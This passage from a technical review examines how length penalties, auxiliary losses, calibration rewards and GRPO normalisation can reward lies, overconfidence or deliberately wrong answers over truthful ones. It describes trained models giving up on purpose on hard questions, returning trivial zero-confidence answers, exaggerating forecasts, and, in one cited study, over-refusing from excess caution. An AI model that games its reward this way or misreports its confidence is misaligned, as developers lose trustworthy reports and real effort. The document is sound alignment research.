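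DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. If a developer added the same reward to the matching payment, a truthful response with 4% of its reasoning in another language would only earn the same total reward as a lie with reasoning entirely in the target language.

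In DeepSeek's comparison, the language reward slightly lowered performance on coding and left performance on mathematics about the same. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find reasoning in a consistent language easier to read. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without a language reward, the model's accuracy rose, but it answered every question in English.

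A model may reason less well in some languages, reach a wrong answer and report it truthfully, so lower accuracy is not evidence of a reversal. To detect a reversal, researchers would have to compare the answer the model reached with the one it reported.

### Whether the truthful report is the longer one

Suppose training uses the matching reward with a length penalty of 0.002 per token. If the truthful report needs a 30-token caveat that the lie can omit, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.06, leaving it 0.02 behind the lie. If the lie instead needs a 30-token cover story, the truthful report leads by 0.10. A length bonus of the same size would have the opposite effect in each case.

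In long factual answers, the more truthful report is often shorter. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a model that marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it answers. When the researchers randomly changed "unreliable" marks to "reliable", the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. A length penalty on such answers would tend to discourage unsupported claims.

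Rewards for factual accuracy can shorten answers without any length penalty. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers, and rewarding them for making more claims lowered their factual accuracy. *BalCapRL* (2026) describes an image-captioning model whose captions became shorter than those of the original model, possibly because it was avoiding mistakes. The researchers countered this by penalizing captions whose length fell outside a set range. A developer who wants informative answers may need such a penalty, but it can also penalize a model for leaving out a doubtful detail.

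In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding shorter reasoning can go along with more honest answers. Reasoning models wrote more on questions that lacked necessary information than on answerable ones, whereas people in a small study put similar effort into both. The researchers used GRPO to reward models for working out efficiently whether a question could be answered. On average, abstention performance improved by 14.7% and reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer other questions. This reward specifically encouraged models to check for missing information, so the result may not apply to a simple penalty per token.

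The effect of a length penalty can also change during training. According to *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), shorter responses were more often correct early in training, so the length penalty and the correctness reward favoured many of the same responses. The link between shorter length and correctness later weakened. Larger penalties shortened responses faster but lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

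In *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning without a penalty on long reasoning increased the median answer from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens and raised accuracy from 22.8% to 24.6%, but the model failed about 2% more often on criteria that required it to avoid hallucination. With the penalty, answers were shorter but accuracy was only 20.9%, lower than before reinforcement learning. Long answers may contain more false claims, but the reasoning behind them can still be necessary.

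Shorter reasoning may also make a model overconfident. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) examined tasks with several correct solutions. As the tasks became harder, models that reasoned briefly missed more solutions but stayed confident, while models that reasoned at length became less confident. The evidence is less clear for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports only weak correlations between sycophancy and reasoning length, positive for some models and negative for others.

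### A length penalty that reduced accuracy and calibration

The most direct test of a length penalty's side effects comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on general user requests. The reward was

reward-model score − λ × tokens/100,

where λ is the price of 100 tokens. The reward model was an 8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between responses. The researchers trained four models, each with a different random seed, at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. Each run lasted 600 steps, with four responses per prompt, a limit of 256 tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.02.

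They then measured response length on new requests and tested the models on two sets of questions with known answers, the multiple-choice MMLU and the free-form TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the models also had to state their confidence in each answer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones after the user questioned them.

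| Average of four runs | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Flip rate | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

At λ = 8, length, confidence, TriviaQA accuracy, calibration error and AUROC all changed by statistically significant amounts, while MMLU accuracy and the flip rate did not. At λ = 4, the signs of overconfidence were at or near the limit of what four runs could detect. Even at λ = 8, the size of the loss in TriviaQA accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

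The models trained without a penalty had about the same confidence and accuracy as the original model, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because training reduced one unwanted feature, length, but increased another, overconfidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher stated confidence.

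The length penalty for a 30-token caveat is 0.3λ, or 0 points at λ = 0, 1.2 at λ = 4 and 2.4 at λ = 8. Adding the caveat raises the total reward only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models hedge and elaborate more when uncertain, and that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. A length penalty would then add to an existing bias against caveats.

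This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly. Average length fell by 34 tokens between λ = 0 and λ = 8, about the length of one caveat, but they did not measure how much of the deleted text was hedging. The runs without a penalty used the same reward model, and confidence did not rise in them. The researchers interpret this to mean that training began to favour confidence only once extra length reduced the reward.

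The experiment also doesn't show that a length penalty can overturn a truthful mechanism. The reward came from a learned preference model, which might have scored some false answers higher than true ones even without the penalty, so there was no truthfulness margin to measure. The researchers also didn't separately measure what the models believed. A model that states 84% confidence and is right 41% of the time may be misreporting its belief or accurately reporting a mistaken one.

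The same length penalties would be far too high for the two-agent example. At λ = 4, a single token subtracts 0.04, the whole margin by which the matching reward favors a truthful report. To keep a truthful report with a 30-token caveat ahead, λ would have to be below 0.13 with the matching reward and below about 0.011 with the log reward. With a margin of 0.9 from a correctness check, λ could be almost 3. Even a penalty below these limits may have a larger effect in GRPO when all sampled reports earn the same reward before the penalty, because only length then distinguishes them.

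### Shorter responses that endorse the user

In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's actions were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for differences between models and posts. That is roughly 30 tokens at about four characters per token, so a length penalty would favour endorsement about as much as it favours leaving out a caveat.

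The researchers found no reliable link between length and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on who was at fault. The data also do not show that shortening a response makes it more sycophantic. In the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change the flip rate, but that rate measures how often models abandon correct answers under pressure, not how often they endorse someone's behaviour. The original model's flip rate was already 0.65, which may have left little room for an increase.

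### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Researchers often test a correction for length bias by scoring a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that these scores can be the same whether the correction improves the trained policy or makes it worse, even if the test includes the true reward of every response.

The proof uses a response with three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The original reward is the sum of all three, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the correction removes length from the sum. The features are uncorrelated in the fixed test set but may be correlated in the reference policy's own responses.

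Under a KL penalty, removing the reward for length makes long responses less likely, along with whatever features tend to accompany length in the reference policy. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, average accuracy changes by

−(correlation of length with accuracy)/β,

and average confidence changes by the same formula with its own correlation. The proof compares four reference policies:

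| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Effect of removing the length reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Accuracy rises |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | Accuracy rises, confidence falls |
| Slightly above 0 | 0.5 | Accuracy and confidence fall |
| 0.5 | 0 | Accuracy falls |

The test responses, their features and both rewards are the same in all four cases, so every score based on them is the same too. The GRPO result would require length to correlate positively with accuracy and negatively with confidence.

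The theorem does not apply if the test responses come from the reference policy and the developer knows β. The developer can then weight each response by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the best policy would do. The estimate is unreliable if the best policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives, because the sample will contain few of them.

The proof shows that fixed tests can fail completely, but it does not show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which scores on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. Such tests can help developers choose between reward models, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any particular training run.

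An experiment with five reward models tested a correction that estimated how scores rise with length across all responses and subtracted this trend. On a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the correction failed among responses to the same prompt, where the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

The second correlation matters more for truthful reporting, because the policy chooses between a truthful and a false response to the same prompt. The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. With one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers from 71.5% to 67.9%.

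A second theorem shows that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes in the table by training one policy with the length term and one without it, then comparing their average true reward and the averages of other features that should not have changed. Developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, though it is close to true by definition, since Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these averages. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported all of these measurements.

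The comparison detects only changes in the features that the developer measures. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but a penalty can have other effects. They cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied the same kind of per-token penalty to three models with a different reward model. Late in training, those models refused requests out of excessive caution. A developer who checked only for overconfidence would have missed this.

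## Auxiliary losses and second objectives

Besides adding length and format terms, developers can train a model on two tasks at once. For example, they can train it to earn a reward and imitate sample texts, or to answer correctly and state an accurate confidence. Both tasks change the same parameters, so training on one can change what the model reports in the other.

### Supervised losses on demonstrations

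A supervised loss trains a model to reproduce given texts, called demonstrations. Lambert describes one such loss, used to keep a model good at predicting ordinary text. Suppose a developer adds a supervised loss to the matching payment in the two-agent example, and 80% of the demonstrations contain lies about the signal.

Let p be the policy's probability of telling the truth, d the share of demonstrations that tell it, and w the weight of the loss. Leaving out a constant, training maximises

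0.04p + w[d ln p + (1 − d) ln(1 − p)].

The policy is the same softmax policy as before, with one number for each report. Widening the gap between the two numbers raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). The payment therefore pushes the policy toward the truth with a strength of 0.04p(1 − p), while the loss pushes it toward the demonstrations with a strength of w(p − d). Training settles where the two are equal:

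margin × p(1 − p) = w(p − d).

At p = 50%, the left side is a quarter of the margin and the right side is w(0.5 − d). The lie ends up more likely than the truth if the right side is larger there, which means

2w × (1 − 2d) > margin.

With d at 20%, the threshold for w is 0.033. At w = 0.1, the policy settles at 28% truthful. The table gives the truthful share at other weights:

| Weight of the loss | Matching payment, margin 0.04 | Log payment, margin 0.0032 |
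|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.033 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 21% |

The condition is the same as for the forward KL penalty in standard GRPO, with the demonstrations in place of the reference policy. But demonstrations can come from any source, so this loss can make a model less truthful than it was at the start. When w is 0.1, a policy that begins 90% truthful also settles at 28%. When the policy is nearly certain, the incentive to report truthfully does little to counter the loss, because its push contains the factor p(1 − p) and the loss's push does not. At 99% truthful, the loss pushes about 200 times as hard as the incentive.

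The w in the formula is the weight on the report itself. If the program averages the loss over the 200 tokens of a demonstration and the report is one token, a nominal weight of 1 gives the report a weight of only 0.005, and the policy settles at about 90% truthful. If the program also averages the payment's gradient over tokens in the same way, the two divisions cancel and the nominal weight is the one to use.

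The formula also assumes that the demonstrations answer the same prompts on which the model's reports are rewarded. Ordinary text rarely answers those prompts, so it usually affects the reports only through the shared parameters. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart could in principle imitate the text and still report truthfully. The threshold of 0.033 is therefore most relevant to demonstrations of the task itself.

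Developers can avoid the balance by doing the supervised training first. Without a KL penalty, the demonstrations then change only the starting policy. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for softmax policies, a model that has learned to lie 80% of the time needs about 80 steps of training with the matching reward to tell the truth 50% of the time.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried such a warm-up before reinforcement learning on mathematics. They used 500 of the model's own solutions, to which DeepSeek-R1 had added comments on possible errors. On other subjects, the resulting model scored 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an apparently random number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised the score to 49.8%. The researchers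 concluded that most of the loss came from formatting habits the model had picked up in the mathematics training, rather than from forgetting other subjects, which they had first suspected.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

The main experiments in the same paper combine two rewards. The model gives an answer and its confidence q that the answer is correct. It earns 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Damani and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

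The correctness reward does not depend on the stated confidence q, so adding it does not change how much the quadratic score favors honest confidence over any other report. However, the quadratic score could lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose, because the score is highest when the outcome is certain and a deliberately wrong answer makes it certain. If the model gives its best answer, which has a 40% chance of being right, and reports that confidence, its average quadratic penalty is 0.24. If it writes nonsense and states zero confidence, the penalty is zero.

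The correctness reward is just large enough to prevent this. With an honest confidence and a chance p of being right, the expected total is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p and is never below the 0 that nonsense earns. Damani and colleagues proved both parts of this: for any answer, the best confidence is the true chance of success, and among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most.

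Their proof covers any proper scoring rule. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating q when the answer is right, S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong, and λ the reward for a correct answer. As the chance of success rises, the expected total under honest confidence changes at a rate of

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The guarantee holds only if this rate is never negative. For the quadratic score, the bracket is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ keeps the rate nonnegative for all p. With λ = 1, for example, the rate is negative whenever p is below about 27%.

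The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They modified the dataset so that each question came with both, one or neither of its two relevant paragraphs. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty. The table compares RLCR with the untrained model and three other rewards, on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present and on six datasets about other subjects.

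| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Quadratic score only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The model trained on correctness alone stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly removed the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics, calibration error was 0.26 with correctness alone and 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy was 72.9% and 72.7%, respectively.

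The run in the last row of the table started from the model already trained for correctness. Training on the quadratic score alone taught it to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect. When the researchers applied the calibration reward only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

### The margin for trying

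RLCR's guarantee holds by only a small margin on hard questions. When only correctness is rewarded, the expected reward for an honest attempt exceeds that for nonsense by p, the chance of success. Under RLCR the difference is p², so at a 20% chance of success it falls from 0.2 to 0.04, the same as in the two-agent example. A small length penalty could therefore make giving up more rewarding than trying. RLCR also weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01 to the expected reward under correctness alone but 0.02p under RLCR, or 0.002 on a question with a 10% chance of success.

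This may be why RLCR has lowered accuracy in some other runs. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks, including hard competition problems. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, RLCR lowered average accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They did not test whether the small margin on hard questions was responsible.

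The margin is larger if the calibration term has a smaller weight. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to models that list several answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error, so with three answers, each squared error has a third of the weight. An answer with a 20% chance of being right then earns about 0.15 more expected reward than nonsense, instead of 0.04 more.

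Their reward has a different side effect because it does not depend on the order of the answers. On a medical diagnosis dataset, models trained this way found 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR model. But the first diagnosis they listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model.

### Conditions for never rewarding a wrong answer

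Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have RLCR's guarantee. They let the reward for correctness depend on the stated confidence as well. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence and a best effort are optimal, possibly tied with other behaviour, exactly when

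1. f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal at every confidence,
2. their common value is never positive, and
3. f is at least as large as g as q approaches zero.

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. They also mean that f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so if a right answer earns at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does at every confidence. This rewards effort, because the expected reward under honest confidence rises with the chance of success at a rate of f − g. If the common value in the second condition is always negative, honest confidence and a best effort are the only optimum. A reward of 1 or 0 for correctness meets the conditions only in the weak form, because it doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

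Tan and colleagues take a quiz from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues that can be used to build the same rewards. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above t. Averaging the quiz's reward over many values of t, with any non-negative weights, gives a reward that meets all three conditions. Weights of 2(1 − t) give RLCR. Every reward with the guarantee has this form, apart from added constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones.

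The most useful case for a developer is a weight k on the quadratic score. A right answer then earns 1 − k(1 − q)² and a wrong one −kq². An honest attempt earns, on average,

p − kp(1 − p) = p[1 − k(1 − p)],

and a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The bracket is negative when k(1 − p) is more than 1, so for k above 1 the wrong answer earns more whenever the chance of success is below

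1 − 1/k.

| Chance of success | Honest attempt, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

With k = 2, giving up has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any question that the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. The expected reward for an honest attempt starts to rise with the chance of success once that chance passes (k − 1)/(2k), or 25%. Between 25% and 50%, a slightly better attempt therefore earns more, but still less than giving up.

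The log score with a weight of 1 has a higher threshold, about 65%. Tan and colleagues made the score safe in practice by reducing its weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At that weight, the conditions hold for every confidence above 1/203, and the lowest confidence their program could record was 1/202.

In all these cases the stated confidence remains honest, since zero is the right confidence for an answer that is certain to be wrong. Some developers may even prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues describe how to encourage this by subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. Extra effort then raises the expected reward only when the chance of success, p, is above t. When this change is applied to RLCR, an honest attempt earns (p − t)² and giving up with zero confidence earns t², so giving up is better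 until p reaches 2t. A developer who wants the model to start answering at 40% would set t to 20%.

### Results with a weight of 2

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with a variant of GRPO for 500 steps of 64 questions each. They used two mathematics datasets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA. In the modified version, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions have lost one, and hard questions have lost both. The table gives the share of correct answers after training:

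| Questions | Correctness only | k = 1 | k = 2 | Log score, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| BigMath, hard | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| DeepMath, easy | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepMath, medium | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, medium | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
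| HotpotQA | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With k = 2, the model stopped solving DeepMath problems but lost almost no accuracy on BigMath. On HotpotQA-Modified, it lost about 16% of its correct answers to easy questions, 45% to medium ones and 54% to hard ones, so it gave up more often on harder questions. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The log score at its reduced weight caused no such loss on any dataset. Without a correctness reward, the quadratic and log scores brought accuracy to nearly zero on all of them.

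Tan and colleagues warn that a developer could easily miss selective giving up, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model improves on the questions it attempts.

The thresholds explain part of the pattern. On HotpotQA-Modified, the model can tell which questions are hard because it can see that paragraphs are missing. Easy questions have a typical chance of 63%, which is above the 50% threshold for k = 2 but just below the 65% threshold for the log score. This fits the much larger loss under the log score.

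The losses on DeepMath are larger than the incentive alone would explain. A model that gave up only on problems it had less than a 50% chance of solving would still have solved many of the easy ones. Perhaps the model could not tell its good attempts from its bad ones. In that case only its average chance of success matters, and under correctness-only training that was about 45% on DeepMath, 68% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA. Giving up on every problem would then increase the expected reward only on DeepMath, which matches the results, but Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

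### Why training may not follow the incentive

Damani and colleagues found a similar contrast with the log score. In a simple prediction task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It was right 34% of the time with the quadratic score, but with the log score it gave up on nearly every question and had zero accuracy. On HotpotQA, the log score lowered accuracy by less than three points compared with RLCR, and the researchers saw no sign of deliberately wrong answers.

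One difference is how easily the model could discover the higher-reward behaviour. The prompt for the prediction task included the option of answering −1 with zero confidence when unsure. The HotpotQA model had to find an equivalent response on its own, and reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the policy samples. Clay and colleagues' film quotation showed the same dependence on starting probability.

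The incentive to give up was also larger in the prediction task. Under the log score, giving up beats an honest attempt by about 0.30 when the chance of success is 34%, but by only 0.04 when it is 62%.

The test may also have hidden some of the effect. Damani and colleagues made the comparison on HotpotQA questions that included both relevant paragraphs, whereas two thirds of the training questions lacked at least one. A model that had learned to give up only when information was missing would have done well on this test. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Tan and colleagues' run the log score cut accuracy to 20% even on questions with both paragraphs. The two teams' models also differed in size and training settings, and Damani and colleagues suspect that model size and data both matter.

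An overconfident starting policy can also delay the reversal. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − k + 2kq more than a wrong one. With k = 2 and a confidence of 90%, the difference is 2.6, so training at first strongly favours right answers. It favours wrong ones only once the stated confidence falls below 25%. Above that level, the policy gains from giving up only if it changes its answer and its confidence together. A run can end before the reversal, particularly on a dataset where most confidences stay high.

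Accuracy can also fall under a reward that never favours a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested a reward of q for right answers and q + ln(1 − q) for wrong ones, which satisfies all three of their conditions. On DeepMath, it lowered accuracy on easy problems from 0.53 to 0.33. The format rules may have contributed. A response without a valid confidence was scored as if it had stated the worst possible confidence for its answer. For a wrong answer, this meant a reward of about −4.3, compared with −1 under RLCR. If long attempts sometimes ran out of tokens before stating a confidence, training would have discouraged long attempts.

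Rewards with the same optimum can lead to different reports. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, overstating its confidence by 20 points lowers its expected reward by 0.13 under this scheme, and understating it by 20 points lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, either error lowers it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards by how they treat the two errors. Models trained with rewards more lenient toward overstatement generally ended up more overconfident, although every reward except correctness alone has honest confidence as its only optimum.

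Lee and Lee provide an example in which the shared parameters themselves may have mattered. Their method asks the model for two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer, and adds two penalties to RLCR. When the answer is right, the penalty is the squared difference between the two confidences. When it is wrong, the penalty is the squared confidence in the reasoning. If both penalties have weight v, the best confidence to state in the answer is

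p / (1 + vp(1 − p)),

which is always below the true chance p. With v = 0.5, a model that is right 70% of the time should say 63%. Either penalty alone leaves the best stated confidence at 70%, so a developer who checked them one at a time would find no distortion in it.

In the experiments, the two penalties together improved calibration and recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 56.5% and calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.18. The lower optimum doesn't explain the better calibration. On other subjects, the penalty for wrong answers, used alone, reduced the error the most, from 0.20 to 0.15, and that penalty doesn't change the optimal confidence in the answer. A model that learns to state less confidence in its reasoning may also state less in its answer. This would have made the original model's reports more accurate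 because it was overconfident, but it would make an underconfident model's reports less accurate.

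## Reward normalisation inside the training algorithm

Most of the reversals described so far came from a term that a developer added to the reward. GRPO, the algorithm used in many of these experiments, can cause a reversal by itself because it rescales rewards before updating the policy. The rescaling can favour an exaggerated probability over an honest one. It can also make a length bonus of a thousandth of a point the only training signal from a group of responses.

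### The GRPO advantage

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the matching reward is 1 for one of four responses and 0 for the other three. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Programs usually add a tiny constant, ε, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

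Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless if each response's reward does not depend on the other responses. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that forecast events, proves that the subtraction then leaves the direction of the average update unchanged. It only multiplies the size of the update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group.

The division is also fairly harmless when an answer key decides the reward. If rewards are 1 or 0 and a response is right with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), whichever answer is right. Dividing by it changes how much each prompt counts, but not which answer training favours. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the division, not the subtraction of the mean, as the step that changes the objective. Training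 then maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, but both are highest when p is 1. The division becomes a problem when the reward also depends on chance, as it does for forecasts and for many peer-prediction payments.

### An honest forecast that loses

Suppose an event has a 60% probability, and a group contains two forecasts, an honest 60% and an exaggerated 90%. The reward is the quadratic score, so a lower squared error earns a higher reward. With two responses, the division removes the size of the difference between the rewards, so the forecast with the higher reward always gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1.

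| | Squared error of 60% | Squared error of 90% | Advantage of 60% | Advantage of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (60%) | 0.16 | 0.01 | −1 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (40%) | 0.36 | 0.81 | +1 | −1 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The honest forecast has a lower expected error, by 0.09, but the exaggerated one scores better 60% of the time and so has a higher average advantage. Training therefore moves the policy toward 90%, even though the reward is a proper scoring rule and the developer has added nothing to it. The same happens under any strictly proper rule, because a higher forecast always scores better if the event happens. With two samples per prompt, the forecast with the highest average advantage for any event with a probability above 50% is the highest one available.

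Larger groups keep some information about the size of the differences, but they can still favour exaggeration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for the average advantage of a forecast q when the event has probability p:

p × (S₁(q) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (S₀(q) − μ₀)/σ₀.

S₁ is the score if the event happens and S₀ the score if it does not. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each score across the policy's forecasts. Without the two divisors, this would be the ordinary expected score minus its average. With them, training treats the event as if its odds were

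p/(1 − p) × σ₀/σ₁.

If the policy's forecasts cluster closely around some q, the two standard deviations are proportional to the slopes of the two scores at q. Under a smooth proper rule, these slopes must be in the ratio (1 − q) to q for an honest forecast to earn the most. Training therefore pushes the policy toward the true odds multiplied by the odds it currently reports. For an event with a 60% probability, an honest policy is trained toward odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. Once it reports 69%, the target becomes 77%. The target keeps rising until the policy reaches the highest forecast it can make.

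### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on a very small model. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. The model learned which probability to report for each category, choosing from 99 values between 1% and 99%, and its reward was the log score. After training with GRPO, it reported 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a true rate above 50%.

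The second test used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and data from experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes. The model had to state the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Training used groups of four responses. The table includes two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, which do not divide by the group's standard deviation. AUROC measures how well the stated probabilities separate positive outcomes from the rest.

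| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all four, at 75% on the synthetic questions and 67% to 68% on the gene data. A developer who checked only whether forecasts fell on the right side of 50% would have seen almost no difference between them.

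The comparison on the gene data puts GRPO at some disadvantage. For the other algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation score. They took the GRPO model from the same point in training, although its validation score had begun to fall much earlier, to see how it would eventually behave. Stopping GRPO training earlier would probably have given a less overconfident model.

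Ye and colleagues tested a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. It searched an archive of dated news articles and then gave a probability for each possible outcome of an event. They trained it with and without the division, using groups of 16 responses, and tested it on 230 later events. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

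| Training reward | Brier score with the division | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771. Training on a proper score with the division therefore made the forecasts worse than the untrained model's and about as bad as uniform guesses. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison.

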